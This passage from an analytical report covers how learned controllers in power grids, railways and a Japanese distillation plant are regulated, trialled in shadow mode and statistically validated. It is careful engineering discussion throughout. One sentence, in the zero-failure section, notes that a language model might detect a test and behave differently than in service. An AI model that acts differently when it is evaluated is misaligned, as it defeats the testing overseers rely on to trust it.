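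Neither rule requires a company to test whether a controller makes good decisions. A company can prove that only authorised staff installed a model and that nobody tampered with it, even if the model keeps recommending the wrong voltage. Software versions are also a less reliable guide to behaviour than the standards imply. *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor can update a model and change what a tool does without altering the configuration baseline that the utility has to track.

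### Guidance without an approval step

The most detailed official advice on learned systems comes from security agencies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. The partners include agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The document is guidance, so the company that owns the equipment still decides whether to use a learned system.

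CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, both for safety and because some systems respond too slowly. Where a model does control equipment, it advises them to have a person step in when safety thresholds or readings from other sensors call for it. Owners should also decide in advance how poor the model's output can get before conventional automation or manual control takes over. CISA and other agencies say that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

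Testing should begin on purpose-built test equipment, then move to realistic setups with real hardware before the system goes into live operation. Companies should require vendors to disclose where their products contain AI, to warn customers if they find that the AI can give improper advice, and to let the operator switch it off. Logs should identify the AI separately from human users so that investigators can tell who or what issued a command.

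This advice is sensible but gives no numbers. A company that lets a model act on 5,000 devices and one that lets it act on two could both claim to have limited active control. The fallback advice is the easiest to check, because an inspector can ask to see the threshold and watch the handover. But falling back requires a working conventional system and staff who still know how to use it, and CISA lists lost manual skills among the risks.

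In May 2025, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, issued guidance on the ethical use of AI. It describes good practice in governance, risk management and staff competence, and leaves licensed companies responsible under their existing obligations. It does not create a licence for individual AI systems.

The written requirements of the EU's AI Act go further. The Act classes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk and requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. But providers of these systems generally assess their own compliance. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A learned controller that only reduces losses might not fit that description, even if its mistakes could disturb the grid.

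New York's Public Service Commission has started by asking electricity, gas and water companies how they use AI. It opened the inquiry on 17 September 2026, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* explains that the companies had 60 days, until mid-November, to file an inventory of every use and disclose their policies, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that companies must report twice a year.

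The order covers local networks that NERC's standards may miss. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. Read literally, that could include a forecasting spreadsheet or a remedial action scheme. A broad definition is reasonable for a first count, but the commission will have to separate the systems that act from those that advise to find out where a wrong output could move equipment. An inventory would at least give it the kind of list that HSE lacked when it surveyed British industry.

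### Where North American companies use learned systems

Most of the uses that New York's regulators and utilities described are far from closed-loop control. Utility Dive lists outage prediction, equipment inspection, customer service and analyzing drone pictures to find trees near power lines. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to find spare capacity for large new customers. A mistake in any of these could be expensive, but the output goes through a person or a slower process before it affects the grid.

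Grid operators have been similarly careful. ERCOT presents machine learning as a source of advice for its control-room staff. In 2025, PJM announced a partnership with Google and its sister company Tapestry to speed up the studies that new power stations need before they can connect. This is planning work, so engineers have weeks to find an error. Texas RE (2026), the regional body that monitors compliance in Texas, told companies that AI "supports human decisions".

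Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up connection studies. Tools that support operators are advisory, but tools that manage operations could either advise or act automatically. The grid company would still have to authorise any tool to act, because the programme's funding does not give that authority.

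EPRI (2026), the American power industry's research institute, has built a language-model application that lets users ask about live and historical alarms and network data in ordinary English. EPRI presents the project as a question of whether AI can be used safely with such data. The tool does not control equipment, but it could leave an important alarm out of an answer, and operators cannot judge a warning they do not see. They would therefore need to keep the original alarm list in view.

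The National Academies have scheduled a workshop, *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System*, for 26 October 2026. The announcement lists AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions on their own, among the tools that the electricity system may have to integrate safely.

### The risk of acting too slowly

The argument for caution is that a power grid has no safe state to fall back on. If a learned controller malfunctions across a region's grid, switching it off leaves the voltages where it set them, and operators have to restore them while customers keep drawing power. The same error can also appear everywhere the model runs, as it can across a fleet of trains.

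Leaving decisions to people has also contributed to failures. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy failed shortly after 2 p.m. For more than an hour, its operators did not realise how serious the situation was as power lines went out of service one after another. American and Canadian investigators concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before about 4:05 p.m. might have prevented the wider collapse. Nobody gave the order, and there was no automatic scheme to do it.

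The grid has become harder to follow since then, and the American Public Power Association quotes a NERC white paper on the growing complexity of the bulk power system. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, written for Idaho National Laboratory, that ageing equipment and large numbers of small power sources demand faster and more adaptive decisions than traditional methods can deliver. They also cite industry data in which 95 per cent of organisations report little or no measurable return on their AI investments. The need for faster decisions is a reason to look for a better controller, but it doesn't show that a learned one is better.

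The case for a learned controller depends on what it would replace. In the first seconds after a fault, no person is in the loop, so the controller should be compared with a relay or a fixed scheme, which is hard to improve on because engineers can inspect it and it usually works. Over the following minutes, the controller should be compared with a busy operator handling dozens of alarms. In Ohio, before the 2003 blackout, a model that proposed disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of load at 3:30 p.m. could have been very valuable, but it would have needed its own computer and data because FirstEnergy's main system was failing.

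A grid company could combine the two by letting a model choose the settings while a conventional scheme does the switching. Every few minutes, the model would calculate how much generation the scheme should disconnect if one of the three lines failed. Fixed logic would reject any figure outside a range that engineers had studied, and operators could see the setting before a failure occurred. The coordinator would still have to review and approve the model's role, because NERC treats automatic arming, the step that makes a scheme ready to act, as part of the scheme. However, it would judge a limited range of settings instead of every decision the model might make in an emergency.

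## What shadow-mode trials and operating hours can prove

Before a company lets a learned controller act, even within a narrow range of settings, it can run the controller on live data without using its outputs. Engineers call this shadow mode. On the distillation column, the model would read the real sensors and calculate a steam valve position every 15 minutes, and a computer would store the result. The operator would set the valve as usual without seeing that result, so even an absurd one would not affect the column.

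Other trials look similar but produce different evidence.

| Kind of trial | Source of the readings | What happens to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A computer model of the plant | It moves a simulated valve |
| Shadow mode | The real plant | A computer records it |
| Advisory use | The real plant | A person sees it and may act on it |
| Supervised live trial | The real plant | It moves the real valve, and a person can take over |

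An operator who can see the model's suggestions may start to follow them, as people with automated aids often do. The operator's agreement with the model is then poor evidence that the model is right, so a company that wants to compare the two should hide the model's outputs from the operator until the trial is over.

The company normally decides how long the trial lasts and what result is good enough. On a European railway, the assessor and the authority would see the results in the file for the train. A British chemical plant or a North American grid company may be able to switch the controller on without first showing anyone the results.

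### What the recordings show

Shadow mode is a good test of how a model handles real data. Simulators seldom include a transmitter that freezes at its last value for ten minutes, or a reading delayed by a busy network. Shadow mode also shows whether the model produces its output in time on the computer that will run it in service.

Engineers can count how often the plant leaves the conditions the controller was trained on. An 840-hour trial with a decision every 15 minutes contains 3,360 decisions. If 84 of them fall outside those conditions, the company needs a fallback controller for about 2.5 per cent of the time.

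False alarms are easy to count in a shadow-mode trial. If an obstacle detector would have braked 42 times on clear track in 840 hours, it would cause an unnecessary stop every 20 hours on average. The railway can judge whether that is tolerable. Missed obstacles are much harder to count, because a train may meet no obstacles during the trial.

Disagreements between the learned controller and the operator are most useful as cases to investigate. The operator may have been wrong, or the two may have chosen different but equally safe settings. A falling number of disagreements is weak evidence of safety, since the remaining ones may be the dangerous ones. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar objection to safety claims for self-driving cars that rest on human drivers taking over less often.

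The recordings need enough detail to distinguish types of error. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that allows or blocks each movement a self-driving car plans. They show that a failure log that does not separate false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. In their scheme, each entry can include the software version, inputs and operating conditions, so that someone can later work out what the correct decision was.

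### The controller never sees the results of its own actions

In shadow mode, the operator's decisions determine the next set of readings, so the controller never has to handle a situation it created itself. It would have to do this continuously in closed loop.

Suppose the column is 1 °C too hot and the controller proposes a valve movement that would leave it 1.2 °C too cold at the next decision. If the controller were operating the valve, it would then over-correct the other way, leaving the column 1.44 °C too hot. After ten decisions the error would be about 6 °C and still growing. In the shadow trial, the operator brings the temperature back each time, so the recordings contain ten proposals in the right direction, each a little too strong. An engineer who reviewed them one by one might not notice that the controller was unstable.

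A high rate of agreement does not remove this problem. If the controller and the operator agree on 95 per cent of their quarter-hourly decisions, and the agreements are independent of each other, the probability that they agree on all 96 decisions in a day is

0.95⁹⁶ ≈ 0.007

The plant follows the controller's course all day on only about one day in 140. The first disagreement comes after five hours on average, and the rest of the day starts from a state that the operator produced. For the plant to follow the controller's course on half of all days, the controller and the operator would have to agree on 99.3 per cent of decisions.

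Real disagreements tend to cluster, so the share of days without one would probably be higher than 0.7 per cent. But they are likely to cluster during start-ups and upsets, when the company most needs to know what the controller would have done.

The limit matters much less for a model that only perceives or forecasts. If a demand forecast turns out to be 2,000 megawatts too low, engineers can count it as wrong, because nobody used it and so it cannot have affected demand. Salako and Muhammad explain that later recordings can settle whether a monitor was right only if no intervention changed the events that would decide the question. Once a car has braked, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. In shadow mode the model doesn't intervene, but the driver still does. The main question about a controller is where its commands would have taken the plant, and shadow mode leaves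 that open.

### Estimating what the controller would have caused

A company can load the state of the plant at each disagreement into a simulator and let the controller continue from there. Salako and Muhammad describe similar reconstructions for self-driving cars, some of which also model how other road users would have reacted. They warn that the result depends on the simulation model and may not be definitive. Engineers can first check the simulator by replaying the operator's recorded valve movements and comparing the simulated pressure with the recorded one. But that test covers only the states the operator visited, and an unstable controller would soon leave them.

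Off-policy evaluation uses the recordings without a simulator. It estimates how one way of choosing actions would have performed from data collected under another, by giving more weight to the recorded days that resemble what the controller would have done. Suppose each day *i* has a score *R*ᵢ, for instance for purity and steam use. Its weight is the product, over all the day's decisions, of

(probability that the controller would choose the recorded action) / (probability that the operator would choose it)

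and the estimate is the average of weight times score. If operators choose a certain setting in a fifth of similar situations and the controller would choose it in four-fifths, that decision multiplies the day's weight by four.

Most learned controllers in service would give one answer for each set of readings, so a single disagreement reduces the weight of the whole day to zero. With 95 per cent agreement, a year of recordings would contain two or three usable days, each with a weight of about 137, and one lucky day could decide the result. The method becomes practical if the effects of a decision fade quickly. If they fade within two hours, engineers can score periods of eight decisions instead of whole days, and about 66 per cent of those periods contain no disagreement.

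Off-policy evaluation rests on two assumptions that are doubtful in a plant. The first is that operators have sometimes done what the controller would do in each kind of situation, but good operators avoid the extreme settings the company knows least about. The second is that the recordings contain everything that influenced the operators. If operators cut the steam whenever a colleague phones to report a rattling pump, and the call isn't recorded, low steam will precede trouble in the data, and the method will wrongly treat the low steam as the cause.

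A short live trial avoids both assumptions because the controller's commands actually move the valve. The over-correcting controller's fault would show within ten decisions, or two and a half hours, with an operator ready to take over. But a live trial puts the equipment at some risk, and its results apply later only if the chosen weeks resemble the years that follow. It would usually reveal a fault that appears every day but is very unlikely to reveal one that appears once in five years.

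### When has a trial gone on long enough?

The best-known projects offer little that another company could copy. When two Deutsche Bahn engineers described the ARGO inspection robot in 2024, its comparison with human inspectors was still a plan, so no decision had followed. The Jiangsu voltage controller has results, but they are not a decision to let it switch equipment. Zeller explains that the German safe.trAIn project measures its main figure, the share of missed obstacles, offline on validation data with known correct answers rather than by waiting for obstacles on a real line.

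In *Digital Train Control*, Erskine and Milburn (2019), engineers at the consultancy GHD, set out a fuller sequence for trains. They would first train the system in simulated extreme conditions, then test it away from normal traffic, and then run it on many trains in service with a responsible driver supervising. They expect this supervised live trial to build up millions of hours across the fleet until the railway can declare the system "proven in use".

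They also ask how anyone would know whether there had been enough trial running, and report that they knew of no standard for rail, road or any other relevant industry that answered this. Four years later, EPSF also left open how many tests are needed. Neither document sets an exit criterion, meaning a result at which a trial may end and the next step begin.

A company can still write pass criteria for a shadow-mode trial before it starts. It might require that no controller output arrives late, that engineers explain every disagreement of more than three percentage points of valve opening, and that a replay in the simulator shows no growing oscillation. These are sensible conditions for starting a live trial, but to establish how often the controller would fail dangerously, the company also needs to count operating hours.

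### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a controller fails dangerously at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without such a failure is

e^(−*λT*)

If this probability is below 5 per cent, a clean run would have been a surprising result, and statisticians reject that value of *λ*. The largest rate that survives the test satisfies e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, which gives

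*λ* = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

After *T* hours with no failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by *T*. ENEOS Materials first ran its learned controller for 840 hours, which would support a bound of 1 in 280 per hour if nothing dangerous happened. Four years without a failure would support a bound of 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure every sixteen months. The bound is this high because a system that fails every sixteen months on average still has a 5 per cent chance of running for four years without failing.

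| Failure rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one unit | On 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 280 | 840 | 5 weeks | 50 minutes |
| 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 35,000 | 4 years | 35 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row is the European design target for electronic rail functions that could directly cause a catastrophe. Even the "millions of hours" that Erskine and Milburn hope for would be far too few to demonstrate it, since three million hours without a failure support only a claim that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million per hour.

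A single dangerous failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the company needs 58 per cent more running hours to support the same claim. This applies only if the company leaves the controller unchanged, because a model retrained to remove the fault is a new model with no running hours of its own.

For a function that acts only on demand, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of demands rather than the hours of operation. The safe.trAIn target is for an obstacle detector to miss no more than 1 per cent of obstacles. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a railway needs the detector to catch about 300 obstacles in a row. If a train meets one every 10,000 hours, that takes three million hours of driving, which explains why a project would prefer recorded and simulated scenes.

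The rule depends on three assumptions that more hours cannot guarantee. Someone must be able to recognise a dangerous failure, which is difficult in shadow mode because a bad command has no consequences. The trial conditions must resemble future service. The system must also behave the same way in a trial as in use, which is a fair assumption for a valve controller but not for a language model that can detect a test.

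### What a fleet adds

A railway with 200 identical trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, collects a million operating hours annually. It could support a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour after 30 years, while a railway with one such train would need 6,000 years. The 200-train fleet would take about three years to encounter the 300 obstacles in the previous example.

The first row of the table shows why hours can't simply be added up. Fifty minutes on a thousand columns is not equivalent to five weeks on one, because fifty minutes may include no change in the weather and no gradual fouling of the equipment. Similarly, 200 trains running the same model through the same snowstorm do not provide 200 independent tests. Each train should count fully only if it meets different conditions from the others, but all must be similar enough for one train's record to apply to the next.

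*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) identifies similarity as the weak point in pooling evidence from different products or sites. The same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of how alike two products or sites are. Separately trained controllers on two columns have different parameters, so their operating hours should not be pooled without a further argument, even if both came from the same vendor.

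A vendor's record with other products adds little. Littlewood and Strigini suppose that a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its earlier uses, and that the assessor began with no opinion about it. The expected probability of success next time is then

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next controller misses its safety target.

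Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more test miles a self-driving car needs in a second city when an assessor doubts that the city is as safe as the first. In their example, 69 million miles without a fatality in the first city are just enough to support a claim about the car. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further test miles there. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, the car needs about 19 million. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, more than the first city required. These figures combine the test miles with strong earlier evidence about the car, but they show how quickly a small doubt about similarity can cancel the benefit of pooling miles from both cities.

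Dividing a safety target among components doesn't make it easier to demonstrate. Acmena, an Australian consultancy, takes a signalling system with a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ hazardous events per hour and divides that limit equally among 70 units, which leaves about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each. By the zero-failure rule, one unit would have to run for roughly 480,000 years without a hazardous event. Running all 70 at the same time would still take about 6,800 years.

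### Two warnings from 1993

Engineers knew about this problem long before learned controllers. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who begins with no useful information, they found that the probability of running another *t* hours without failure, after *T* clean hours, is

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

After 840 failure-free hours, the chance of another 84 is 91 per cent, and the chance of another 840 is 50 per cent. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours must first have seen a billion. An assessor who starts with a strong belief in the system can do better, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In one example, where a 1,000-hour test is meant to support an even chance of a million failure-free hours, the assessor essentially has to believe in the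 million before the test starts.

A program still needs long test runs after its known faults are fixed. Littlewood and Strigini tracked a command-and-control program as its developers tested it. After 40 failures, the program had run for 22 times as long as it could then be expected to run before failing again. After 130 failures, it had run for about 70 times as long. The common faults had appeared first, so each later improvement took longer. They also note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the program for a long time afterwards.

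Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, they calculated that engineers would wait, on average, 1.14 million years to see one failure with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units. The single-unit figure is longer than the 340,000 years in the table mainly because 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour.

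They found an exception for slow systems. Test time depends on the number of decisions, so a system that decides rarely and can be tested quickly needs far less test time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, one with an input an hour needs 32 years, and one with an input a day needs 16 months. By the same formula, a controller that decides every 15 minutes would need about 127 years on one computer, or 46 days on a thousand.

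Butler and Finelli give good reasons not to rely on this. Slow systems usually take longer to calculate each answer, and the test also needs a way to check each answer. Their formula treats every test as an independent trial, but each decision on a column affects the next. They excluded such slow systems from their argument, but the column's controller is one, and computers are now cheap enough to make the calculation of practical interest.

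In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their 1993 paper and agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers could be trusted. They also pointed out that they had never set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone can demonstrate, though other writers often credited them with one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

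The standards have not resolved the tension. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the strictest safety integrity level, while another part of the standard states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable, and the pressure trip on the column is an example of this.

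### Combining earlier evidence with clean running

The zero-failure rule leaves out all evidence from before the trial. A controller that has passed thousands of simulated upsets and runs behind a well-designed checker deserves more trust than one that has only been trained. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence, but it normally requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify that much detail, and when the trial has no failures, the details they invent can determine the result.

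Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed, the assessor states only a probability *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than the engineers' goal *ε*. The method then searches all the sets of beliefs that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claimed limit *p*. After *n* clean hours or miles, the confidence is

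*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a good system only just meets its goal, and a bad one is so slightly worse than the claimed limit that testing is least likely to expose it.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The simple rule, which uses no earlier evidence, requires 275 million miles without a fatality for 95 per cent confidence. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs 69 million, but one who is only 10 per cent sure needs 476 million, more than under the simple rule.

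The same calculation gives more manageable numbers for the column. Suppose the company wants to show that the controller issues at most one dangerous command in 10,000 hours, and its engineers aimed for one in a million hours. The simple rule requires almost three and a half years of running without a dangerous command. The company needs only ten months if it has 90 per cent prior confidence that the engineers met their goal, but nearly six years if it has 10 per cent.

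The method does reduce the time needed, but the ten months only raise the assessor's confidence from 90 to 95 per cent. Earlier evidence must already justify the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. A company that relies on the trained model alone will find such confidence much harder to justify. The method is also impractical for the strictest rail target, 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even if the assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence in a goal a hundred times stricter, showing that the system meets the target would take about 86,000 years.

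Under these assumptions, one failure greatly increases the number of miles required. Zhao and colleagues calculate that supporting a claim about the car that is roughly 2.6 times stricter would take 3.9 billion miles in total if there were a single fatality, compared with 1.15 billion under a common Bayesian method that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely.

Most of these calculations also assume that each hour is an independent test. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that the assumption makes little difference early on, but after very long testing it can produce the most optimistic conclusion consistent with the assessor's beliefs. Without it, more failure-free tests can eventually reduce confidence, because a million successes in nearly identical situations may amount to only one test.

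Even so, a modest amount of running is very good at exposing a seriously bad system. At a workshop in June 2025, Strigini (2025) gave the example of a type of airliner that has passed certification. Suppose 90 per cent of such types have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, but the other 10 per cent have one on every hundredth flight. The risk on a new type's first flight is about

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

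Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the certification was wrong. A bad aircraft type would almost certainly have an accident within 500 flights, so after 500 flights without one, the risk on the next flight falls to about 7 in a million. But those flights would provide almost no evidence of whether the accident rate is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹.

Even thorough safety assessments can turn out to be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes keeping operation small at first and extending it as safe running accumulates. The evidence at each point then has to support only the next period of use, which is much easier to justify than safety over the system's whole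 life.

### Near misses and simulated emergencies

A plant manager could object that counting only hours and accidents ignores most of the evidence. Near misses are far more common than accidents, and a simulator can produce more emergencies in one night than a plant has in a century. Researchers are trying to use this evidence formally. *CUBICS* (2026), for example, combines tests, field data and near misses to estimate a level of confidence for each kind of situation, partly because driving enough miles to demonstrate safety directly is infeasible.

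Counting near misses could support a much lower estimate of the accident rate than operating hours alone. Suppose a controller has 20 near misses and no accidents in 10,000 hours. The hours alone support a claim that the rate is no higher than about 3 × 10⁻⁴ accidents per hour. If one near miss in 1,000 leads to an accident, the estimated rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 150 times lower. But the company needs evidence for the one-in-1,000 figure, and its old records describe near misses under human control. A learned controller may have different kinds of near misses and recover from them less often.

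Near misses are most informative when danger builds up gradually. Pressure in a column must pass 7 bar before it reaches a limit of 8, so engineers can learn from how often it gets close. But an obstacle detector may recognise 1,000 people and then miss the next one with no earlier sign of difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini warned that software failures tend to come from particular combinations of events rather than from an identifiable stress that rises towards a limit.

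Simulated emergencies can help test the detector. If it finds all of 10,000 simulated obstacles, the zero-failure rule puts its miss rate below 3 in 10,000. If a real obstacle appears once every 10,000 hours, the detector would then miss fewer than 3 × 10⁻⁸ obstacles per hour. Supporting that claim without simulation would take 100 million hours of driving. But if 1 per cent of real obstacles are of a kind that the simulator leaves out, and the detector misses all of them, the true rate is at least 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is more than thirty times the calculated limit, and running the simulator for longer would not reveal the error.

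*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that sufficient testing may be feasible for a system if engineers can automate the tests or have high confidence in a realistic simulation. It contrasts such systems with cars, which meet a wide variety of surroundings. A distillation column is more like the systems that can be tested this way, since engineers understand its physics and can compare the simulator with years of plant data. Trains on an open railway line are more like cars because their surroundings vary.

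A company can often support a stronger claim than its accident-free hours alone allow. On the column, the most dependable way is to count demands on the pressure trip, meaning the times it has to act. Four years without a demand support an upper limit of about 0.75 demands a year. If the trip is separate and fails on no more than 1 demand in 200, the accident rate is below 0.004 a year, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That limit is 200 times lower than the same four years could support without the trip.

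## Handing over control in stages

Only a live trial can show how a plant behaves under a controller's own commands, but any bad command then reaches real equipment. Companies therefore tend to give a controller very little authority at first and extend it as the evidence improves. In staged autonomy, each stage needs a limit on what the controller may do, a standard of evidence for moving to the next stage, a named person who decides whether the evidence meets that standard, and a way to return to the previous stage.

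On a distillation column, the first live stage might let the model move the steam valve between 40 and 45 per cent, on day shifts only. After 30 days, the company could widen the range to 35 to 50 per cent if engineers had explained every alarm and every operator takeover. The plant manager would decide whether to widen it, and an operator could return the valve to conventional control at any time by pressing a button. Leaving out any of these elements weakens the scheme. For example, if nobody writes down the condition for widening the range beforehand, the company can count almost any 30 days as a success.

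A gradual roll-out to more sites differs from a staged handover because the system gains no authority. A company that installs the same advisory system on one column, then ten, then a hundred may find faults that depend on the site, and a fault it has missed will affect fewer plants at first. But running the system in advisory mode, even at many sites, doesn't show what happens when the model moves a valve by itself.

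### Two valves at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials distils butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at Yokkaichi in Japan. Operators of one column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. Staff had tried and failed to automate the job with conventional controllers, partly because changes in the weather kept disturbing the column. In 2020 Yokogawa, which supplies the plant's control system, proposed a learned controller. The plant then belonged to JSR, which sold the business to the ENEOS group in April 2022.

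Yokogawa had already tried its reinforcement-learning method on easier tasks. According to Yokogawa (2022), the method controlled the water level in a set of three training tanks in 2019 and a simulated chemical plant in 2020. The fullest account of the later stages is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article reporting a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials.

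| Stage | What the model could do | What the companies checked | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator and engineering review | Move simulated valves only | Stability on past data, response to past problems, energy benefit, and whether engineers could explain its behaviour | More training |
| Advisory mode, six months | Recommend settings, which operators typed in if they accepted them | Stability, product quality and the opinion of veteran operators | Operators could reject a setting |
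| Closed loop, 35 days | Move both valves within rule-based limits | Manual takeovers and off-spec product | Operators could stop the model and return to normal control |
| Closed loop, about a year | The same | Stability in all seasons, and steam use | The same |

The plant's alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed active while the AI system controlled the column in closed loop. The companies also planned how staff would respond if the system malfunctioned.

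In their public accounts, the companies don't say who decided on each step or what results they required before moving on. JSR was responsible for evaluating safety and validity, so it presumably made the decision to close the loop.

The model ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. In that time the column produced nothing off-spec and no operator took over. The run was far too short to find rare failures, but it showed that the controller could hold the column steady on its own. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for about a year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March 2023 that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the controller. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems with the model.

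The best-known result is a cut in steam of about 40 per cent. Yokogawa measured this against the steam that operators had previously used to hold the liquid level, which may not be all the steam the column uses. If it was a fifth of the total, the column would save 8 per cent overall. The comparison is with manual control, so it doesn't show how a better conventional controller would have done. All these figures come from the vendor and its customer, who both benefit from a success.

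The two companies' accounts also differ on which model produced the results. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new, more stable version that started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa says the same model stayed in use after the shutdown and presents this as a strength. If there was a new version, the 35 days and the six months of advisory use were with the earlier one, and it is unclear which stages the new one repeated.

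### Operators who asked before stopping it

During the 35 days, operators called a member of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff later told Yokogawa that operators had become comfortable with it and could even learn from watching it.

The operators could stop the model, but some felt they needed permission to do so. The trial's main result, that no one took over manually, therefore depended partly on what they were told on these calls. A short call does little harm on a column that needs an adjustment every 15 minutes, but it could use up all the available time in a fast emergency.

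A company that wants to use operator takeovers as evidence should let operators stop the controller without asking permission. It should also avoid making an unbroken run the goal, because then every stop looks like a failure. The company loses a few hours of automatic control when a stop turns out to be unnecessary, but its engineers learn something they need to know from the justified ones.

### How the Japanese guidelines grade a model

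Japan's government supported the trial with money and advice. The industry ministry (METI) subsidised 31 projects under the same programme, most of them to detect faults or monitor equipment remotely, according to its *スマート保安事例集* (a casebook on "smart safety"). The industry and labour ministries and the fire agency also issued guidelines for judging whether a trained model is reliable enough for a plant. The second edition, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), came out ten months before the model at Yokkaichi took over the valves.

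The guidelines divide quality into three layers. "Quality in use" is what the plant needs from the whole system, and "external quality" is what the trained model must deliver to meet that need. "Internal quality" covers how developers build and maintain the model, for instance whether the training data include every season.

The Yokkaichi column is one of seven worked cases in the *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. The model's outputs had to stay within a range that matched the safe limits of the plant's equipment, and its accuracy had to stay above a certain level so that outputs were stable in varied conditions. Another goal was to reduce energy use. The developers trained the model on simulator data and tested it on a year of data from the real column.

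A company then grades how strictly the model must avoid harmful errors. The grades are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Grade 1 corresponds to SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, and the others to functions with no SIL. The ministries do not allow a company to give a trained model a safety function of SIL 2 or higher. For simple cases, the grade depends on how bad the result of an error could be and on what a person does before the output reaches the plant:

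| Worst result of a wrong output | Model acts directly | Model decides and a person confirms | Model informs a person who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of 100 million yen or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Injury that needs medical care, or damage of 10 million yen or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or damage below 10 million yen | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
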